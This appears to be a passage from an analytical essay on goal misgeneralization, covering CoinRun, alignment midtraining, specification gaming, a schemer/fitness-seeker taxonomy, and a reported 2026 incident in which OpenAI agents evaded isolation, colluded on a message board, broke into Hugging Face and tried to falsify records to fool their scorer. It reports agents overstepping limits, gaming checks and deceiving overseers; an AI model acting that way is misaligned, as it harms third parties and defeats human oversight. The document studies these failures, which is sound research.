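Designers could also describe the behavior they want in documents that the model studies before its later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested a version of this idea on a model about the size of its o4-mini. *Midtraining* is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later fine-tuning. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, about AI systems that behave well. Another trained on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

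As expected, the model that had learned from good examples did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, and the one that had learned from bad examples did worst. In conversations, these two models scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model that had read no such documents. On multi-step tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

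So the documents influenced the models most when the test resembled the documents, which is where designers need them least. OpenAI suggests, among other possibilities, that both sets of documents made the subject of AI behavior more prominent to the model, whichever behavior they described. The documents were stories about AI systems. OpenAI leaves for future work a test of documents about a developer's written specification, which would be closer to a statement of purpose.

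Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that later training can also weaken the effect of such documents, even when it is unrelated to them. The advantage of their documents, which were meant to influence a model's values, disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning.

### Does stating the goal make it the intended one?

The two CoinRun designers wanted different things but got identical agents. If two designers fine-tune a model on capitalized Spanish, one may want the Spanish and the other the capitals. They can train with different instructions and get different models, so a designer's purpose can affect what the model learns. One objection to judging an agent by rewards it never received was that those rewards had no influence on it. That objection doesn't apply to instructions the learner read in training, because they could have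 influenced it.

A stated goal is also a practical standard because the statement exists before the test, other people can read it, and nobody has to reconstruct what the designer was thinking.

But a sentence can influence the learner without stating the intended goal. In the coding experiment, one instruction that led to more correct code asked for solutions that would pass only the visible test. The designers didn't want such code. Their purpose depended on a plan to remove the instruction afterwards, and the model had no information about that plan. If the intended goal were whatever the prompt requested, the improved model would count as a failure.

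A designer can sincerely misstate her goal. She might write "reach the coin" for an agent that is supposed to find exits, just as she might reward coins for convenience. An agent that followed her statement might then turn aside for a coin on a ledge when she wanted it to find the exit. A statement is usually better evidence of the designer's purpose than the reward is, but it isn't conclusive. It is weak evidence when she had another reason for writing it, as in inoculation prompting.

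### Departing from a stated goal

If a language model has an accurate statement of the goal and does something else, that seems worse than the CoinRun agent running past the coin, because the agent had no such statement to disregard. Whether it is a different kind of failure depends on whether the model could use the statement. The agent that kept following a misleading partner also had the relevant information, in the form of penalties, but had never learned how to use it.

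An experimenter can check this by changing the statement while keeping the examples or rewards fixed. She could train or prompt one copy of the model with the correct statement, one with its opposite, one with an irrelevant sentence and one with nothing. If all four copies behave the same way in the distinguishing situations, the statement had no effect, and the failure is much like the CoinRun agent's. Gopher's prompt had a sentence that covered expressions with no unknowns, but the model still output a question about what 6 was before adding 6 and 2. To learn whether Gopher disregarded that sentence or never used it, an experimenter would have to reword the sentence and leave the ten worked examples unchanged.

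If the copies follow their different statements in most situations, a departure in one situation needs another explanation. The experimenter can ask the model what the statement requires in that situation. A wrong answer suggests that the model misunderstood the statement. If the model answers correctly and still does something else, a lack of information can't explain the failure, which in this respect differs from the CoinRun agent's.

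Even this result wouldn't show that the model deserves blame the way a person might. The model could describe the goal correctly because it learned to describe goals from text, while its actions depend on habits learned from reward. But the result would show designers that stating the goal more clearly is unlikely to solve the problem.

### What a statement leaves open

A statement of the intended goal can fit all the same goals as the reward. The original description of CoinRun mentions both the coin and the end of the level, so an agent that could read it would still not know which one to pursue when the coin was somewhere else. To single out the intended goal, the statement has to cover situations where the goals call for different behavior, so its writer has to think of those situations first. Inoculation prompting has the same limitation, because designers have to know which unwanted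 behavior to name.

A clear statement can also conflict with the reward. If the prompt asks for a general solution but training rewards any code that passes the visible tests, the model learns to disregard the prompt each time it earns reward by cheating. Wichers and colleagues change the instruction to match the behavior shown in the examples. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a related method for cases where the model generates its own answers. The model first answers prompts that discourage misbehavior. Training then treats those answers as responses to prompts that permit it, so a dishonest answer that earns reward doesn't teach the model to disobey. The method reduced several kinds of cheating, including code written just to pass incorrect tests.

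These methods have drawbacks. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behavior. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that the protection weakens with longer training in some settings.

If designers don't resolve a conflict between a model's specification and its training reward, the model may learn a compromise. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, an essay about written specifications for AI systems, describes a model that learns most of the values in its specification, plus some unprincipled exceptions that earn a lot of reward. If the exceptions are rare, its answers would look almost the same as those of a model that had learned the whole specification.

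The hardest tie to break is between following the statement and appearing to follow it. If the people or programs that assign reward detect every departure from the statement, both goals earn full reward. If they sometimes miss departures that increase reward, appearing to follow the statement can earn more. Designers can't break this tie by adding "follow these instructions even when nobody is checking", because a model whose goal is only to appear obedient has the same reason to appear to follow that sentence.

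Breaking the tie requires situations in which the model believes it could depart from the statement unnoticed, but the designers can see what it does. Even then, the model may recognize the test. OpenAI raises the possibility that its own documents improve a model's scores by making it better at noticing when it is being evaluated.

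## Drawing conclusions about real systems

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently once the test is over. The CoinRun agent could not recognize a test, but it only controlled a character in a small video game, and researchers study it mainly to learn about systems that book meetings and write software. How much they can learn depends on which features of the experiment those systems share.

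### What a demonstration establishes

CoinRun and the later experiments show that an agent can keep its skills after a distribution shift but use them for something other than the intended goal. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen. Without one, someone could reasonably have expected skills and goals to fail together, leaving the agent incompetent in unfamiliar situations.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, calls studies of goal misgeneralization the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". "Spontaneous" is a poor description of CoinRun, because the experimenters put the coin at the end of the level during training. The paper also says the agent in the colored-sphere experiment was trained to follow its partner, but that agent earned reward only for visiting spheres. If it had been rewarded for following, its later behavior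 would have been what the reward favored and would not count as goal misgeneralization.

A demonstration also can't show how often the failure happens. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind came across only two of the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* without setting out to produce them, the colored spheres and InstructGPT, and InstructGPT may not be a case of the failure. They also keep a public list of examples and invite others to add to it, but people have little reason to report a system whose goal generalized as intended, so the list can't provide a rate.

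The DeepMind researchers would like someone to take the features that stayed fixed in training, vary them in testing, and measure what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization and whether the effect changes as models get larger. This would be much better evidence than a list of examples, but the fraction depends on how the experimenter counts features. For example, "no war in Europe" and "no major war anywhere" could be one feature or two. Training 100 agents with different random seeds, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, avoids this problem and gives a real frequency, but only for one kind of maze.

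### Features that never change in training

The main argument for expecting the same failure in real systems is that no training covers every situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists some conditions that have held throughout the training of existing systems. There has been no major world war, clean water has been cheap and fairly plentiful in developed countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. For each condition, some goals call for the same actions as the intended goal only while the condition holds, so exact ties between goals should be common.

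That doesn't mean failures are common. Suppose training holds $k$ features fixed, each feature changes in a given year with probability $q$, and each change leads to goal misgeneralization with probability $p$. If the features are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a year is

$$1-(1-pq)^k$$

With 1,000 fixed features, a 5% chance that each one changes and a 1% chance that a change causes a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. If a change has only a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the result is about 0.5%. I made these numbers up to illustrate a gap in the argument, which gives a good reason to think that $k$ is large but no reason to prefer one value of $p$ over another. The calculation also assumes that features change independently, which is unrealistic because a war or a pandemic changes many at once.

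The pandemic example comes from the DeepMind researchers, who imagined an assistant that had always booked restaurants for Alice. When the pandemic begins, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows what she wants but tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant, falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

The example combines two failures. Booking another restaurant out of habit resembles the CoinRun agent running past the coin. Lying to Alice to change her mind goes much further, and CoinRun provides no evidence for it. The lie also requires that training left open what to do when she refuses a booking. A real scheduling assistant would have dealt with many users who said no, and would have lost reward if it argued with them. The example shows well how a feature can stay fixed without anyone noticing, but it is a weak prediction.

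The researchers add that failures could spread. If many powerful systems are in use, a change in the world might make a few of them fail, and those failures would change the world further for the rest. This is speculation, but if it is right, assuming that failures are independent would understate how bad the worst years could be.

Even the program that computes the reward is a fixed feature of training. *A misalignment taxonomy*, a forum post that sorts failures by cause, gives the example of a system that pursues the output of one particular Python file instead of the abstract rule that the file implements. The two are identical throughout training. The post calls this *perfect-correlate misalignment* and notes that no one can yet prove that a training method's inductive bias will rule out such goals.

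### Two models that behave identically

The most worrying ambiguity arises when a system is supervised throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* compares a system that does what its designers intended with one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down. Both earn the same reward under supervision, so training could produce either, even if every reward is correct.

This argument establishes a possibility, but it doesn't show that each outcome is equally likely. The paper says that inductive biases will typically make one outcome much more likely in practice. The argument also assumes that the second system knows about its situation. If it does, the usual remedy fails. Moving some of the coins gives an end-seeker a lower reward than a coin-seeker, but adding more varied supervised tasks doesn't lower the reward of a system that behaves well whenever it believes someone is watching.

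*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, divides the second kind of system further. It describes three main kinds of motive that would lead a model to act in ways that cause training to keep those motives.

| Motive | Why training keeps it | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| *Fitness-seeker*: wants reward, or to be what training selects | It does whatever earns reward | New ways of getting reward when they become available |
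| *Schemer*: has a long-term goal of almost any kind | Surviving training gives it influence it can use later | Attempts to gain power, such as disabling oversight |
| *Kludge*: has a collection of aims that happen to fit the training tasks | Each aim earns reward on those tasks | Familiar habits, and little skill at radically new strategies |

The CoinRun agent is closest to a kludge, with "keep moving right" as one of its aims. A fitness-seeker in the same game would have taken the coin on the ledge.

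The post assumes that training rewards some cheating, and all three motives would lead a model to cheat whenever that increases its reward. A model that always did what its designers wanted would get less reward, which is why the intended motive isn't in the table. If every reward were correct, the intended motive would belong there as a fourth row. So a developer who catches a model cheating learns that the reward was wrong somewhere, but not which motive caused the cheating. The motive matters because only some of the three would lead a model to look for new ways to deceive people after deployment.

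The classification is a list of hypotheses, and the post includes no experiments to choose between them. The post also acknowledges that it leaves out the possibility that a model may reflect on its own motives and change them, and suggests that this could turn out to be the main influence on advanced systems' motives.

### How far the comparison holds

An agent trained only on CoinRun knows nothing about people, so it could not have guessed what its designers wanted. A language model has read about games, money and employers, and might often choose as a person would between goals that fit the reward equally well. This is a serious reason not to treat the coin result as a forecast for language models. A model could still know what people want without pursuing it, as Alice's assistant does, but that example is imaginary. In experiments where developers state their intentions during training,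 this information seems to guide the model's later behavior in some cases but not others. The CoinRun agent had no such information, so we can't use its result to predict which will happen.

The experimenters also chose which features to tie together in training. They knew that the coin and the wall coincided, and they tested the one change that would separate them. Most real training data is messier, and accidental variation will often break a tie that no one noticed. In CoinRun, moving the coin on 2% of levels made a large difference. But no one chose the tie in the colored-sphere experiment to produce a failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* also notes that researchers have often failed to include the relevant variety in training data for image classifiers, even though the task is fairly simple. So CoinRun can't be used to estimate how often these failures occur in real systems, but developers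 may still miss the ties that matter.

Another difference is that CoinRun had one group of designers and no users. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These groups often want different things. Suppose the company that makes Alice's assistant earns a commission on every restaurant booking and trained the assistant to maximize bookings. Then the assistant does what its developer intended but acts against Alice's wishes. *A misalignment taxonomy* uses the term *human misalignment* for cases where the developer's goal is itself the problem because it is morally wrong, other people reject it, or it was not chosen democratically.

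Verdicts are still possible when there are several parties, but each verdict has to specify whose intention it uses. Alice and the company can both accept that the assistant departed from what Alice asked for, but they could argue over whether it "has the wrong goal" without resolving it, because that claim doesn't specify whose intention counts.

In many real cases, people can also recognize harm without agreeing on a goal. If the assistant lies to Alice about a vaccine, she has good reason to stop using it, whether its goal was restaurants, commissions or something else. Recognizing the harm is often enough to decide whether to switch a system off or compensate someone, but it is less useful for predicting what the system will do next. An assistant whose goal is restaurant bookings is harmless to a user who hates video calls, whereas one that says whatever ends an argument might lie to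 her about anything. Choosing how to fix the assistant also depends on why it lied.

### Caution instead of a goal

In 2026, some safety researchers are framing the problem around generalization instead of goals. They judge a system by its behavior, so a system that acts as people want in some situation counts as aligned in that situation, and they ask whether it will keep behaving well in others. They expect it often won't, because training can't teach a system what people want in every situation. For example, training a robot to make coffee on an empty counter doesn't teach it whether breaking a vase there would be good, bad or neutral. These researchers therefore want systems to detect unfamiliar situations and then either ask for help or take a safe action, such as doing nothing.

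*Goal Misgeneralization* similarly suggests keeping every policy that did well in training and consulting a person whenever those policies disagree. In CoinRun, the system would ask about the coin on the ledge. According to the paper, such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the policies agree. If it averages over the policies instead, its behavior depends heavily on how much weight each one gets at the start.

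An agent also has to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, but a level with a coin on a ledge looks much like any other. When researchers let a CoinRun agent ask for help, sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than the simple rule of asking after a long time on a level without finishing it.

A cautious agent lets the designer postpone choosing the intended goal, but she still has to choose it. The helper in that experiment had trained on levels with scattered coins, so it already pursued the coin. A helper from a designer who wanted an agent that finds exits would have given different advice. Postponing the choice still helps a designer who has never thought about coins on ledges, because she can make it when the first one appears, before the agent has run past it.

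### The coin in the International AI Safety Report

Over 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), which many governments use as a summary of the evidence. In a short box on how misalignment can arise, the report gives the coin experiment as its example of how a model "may draw incorrect general lessons from its training data".

The box sensibly presents the coin example as a way that misalignment can happen, without claiming anything about how often it does. The surrounding chapter is about people losing control of AI systems, and it lists three things this would require: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The coin result is relevant only to the second, and only as an illustration.

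But the box leaves out that the training data fit both goals, so even a more intelligent agent could not have learned from the original levels which one was intended. A reader who learns that the agent drew an "incorrect" lesson will probably assume that it could have. The box also says that the researchers trained the agent "to collect a coin", which treats their intention as a fact about the training. Two more sentences could have explained that the data fit both goals and that moving a small share of the coins largely prevented the failure. Policymakers would then have known that the remedy was to change the training levels.

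The box's definition of misalignment is also narrower than the chapter's. Under the box's definition, a model is misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, while the chapter's definition also includes users, communities and society. This makes no difference in the coin example, but a reader who remembers only the box when considering a deployed system might conclude that an assistant that faithfully follows its developer can't be misaligned.

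Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues are more careful about what training captures. They explain that a developer may train a model to predict the next word when the real aim is a helpful and accurate product, and that the two only partly match. This problem is closer to a misspecified reward than to the underspecified reward in the coin example, and it is at least as relevant to the language models that most readers of the report will have used.

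### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

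OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

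Each agent was told to exploit one particular flaw in a program, using only that flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail. But many of the tasks were impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, while the test's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible.

Listing the candidate goals shows why the impossible tasks matter.

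| Candidate goal | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the specified flaw, or stop | Exploits the flaw | Stops without a solution |
| Obtain the answer | Exploits the flaw, if that is easiest | Looks for the answer elsewhere |
| Get a passing score | Exploits the flaw, if that is easiest | Looks for a way to fool the scorer |

An impossible task distinguishes the first goal from the others, because only an agent with the first goal would give up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

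The two investigations differ on which of the other goals fits better. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues think, on strong evidence, that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. An agent that wanted only the answer would have had no reason to continue.

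#### Did training leave the intention open?

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. When no other channel is available, that training fits "cooperate through the tool" and "cooperate with any agent you can reach" equally well. The agents' habit of improvising other channels probably began as a generalization from this training, as OpenAI believes.

During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared storage. Other agents found them, and a few began to cooperate that way. OpenAI says training then reinforced this cooperation. So an underspecified reward seems to have become misspecified without anyone changing how it worked, because the agents discovered a behavior the designers had not considered.

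#### Did training reward the wrong behavior?

OpenAI's report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although the site had no function for setting one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and also earned reward. OpenAI's reviews found that cheating and this kind of probing both increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

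In the first example, the task itself ruled out what the agent did. The second is less clear, because the instruction required a result that the agent couldn't achieve by permitted means. OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw in training, since developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts. A developer who sometimes rewards clever workarounds and sometimes objects to them has not settled on an intended goal, at least for borderline cases.

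#### Did the agents disregard a stated intention?

The evidence here is much better than for the CoinRun agent, because the instructions excluded other approaches and the agents discussed that restriction at length in the reasoning they wrote while working. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. At least one refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, which a reader quotes in a comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The instructions were therefore clear enough for an agent to follow, and missing information can't explain why most did not.

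The instructions still did not separate the goal of following them from the goal of satisfying the scorer. An agent that expects to fail if it uses the wrong method can either use the right method or make it look as if it did. Much of the agents' work on the message board went into the second option. They tried to alter the records of what they had done, and their reasoning about this was always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. "Satisfy the scorer" therefore describes the agents' behavior better than "follow the instructions" does.

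OpenAI also tested whether the standing instructions and software that it uses in its products would have helped. In preliminary tests, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that a model's instructions or software can greatly affect its behavior. But the comparison changed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

#### What the evidence can settle

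The agents did not behave as OpenAI intended. We can be much more confident of this than of the verdict about the yellow gem, because swapping the labels "intended" and "proxy" here would contradict the written instructions. It is also fairly clear that some training rewards were wrong, though we have to rely on OpenAI's account for this.

It is less clear that those rewards caused the attack. Cheating became more common during training, and the agents later cheated on a larger scale, as one would expect if the first led to the second. But OpenAI's report says that long working times, impossible tasks and messages from other agents also contributed. To measure the effect of the rewards, someone would have to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and run the same test on it. Neither report describes such an experiment.

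Outsiders could not have filled this gap. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work, but their agreed scope did not include how the behavior arose in training, and they could not run the main model involved. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes its interpretation hard to check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would address the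 cause.

OpenAI's planned remedies don't depend on the answer. The company intends to reduce rewards for exploiting weaknesses in its graders, train models to deal safely with messages from unverified channels, and isolate its tests more strictly. That is a reasonable way to prevent another attack when the cause is uncertain. But if the next models behave better, OpenAI won't know which change was responsible unless it tests the changes separately.
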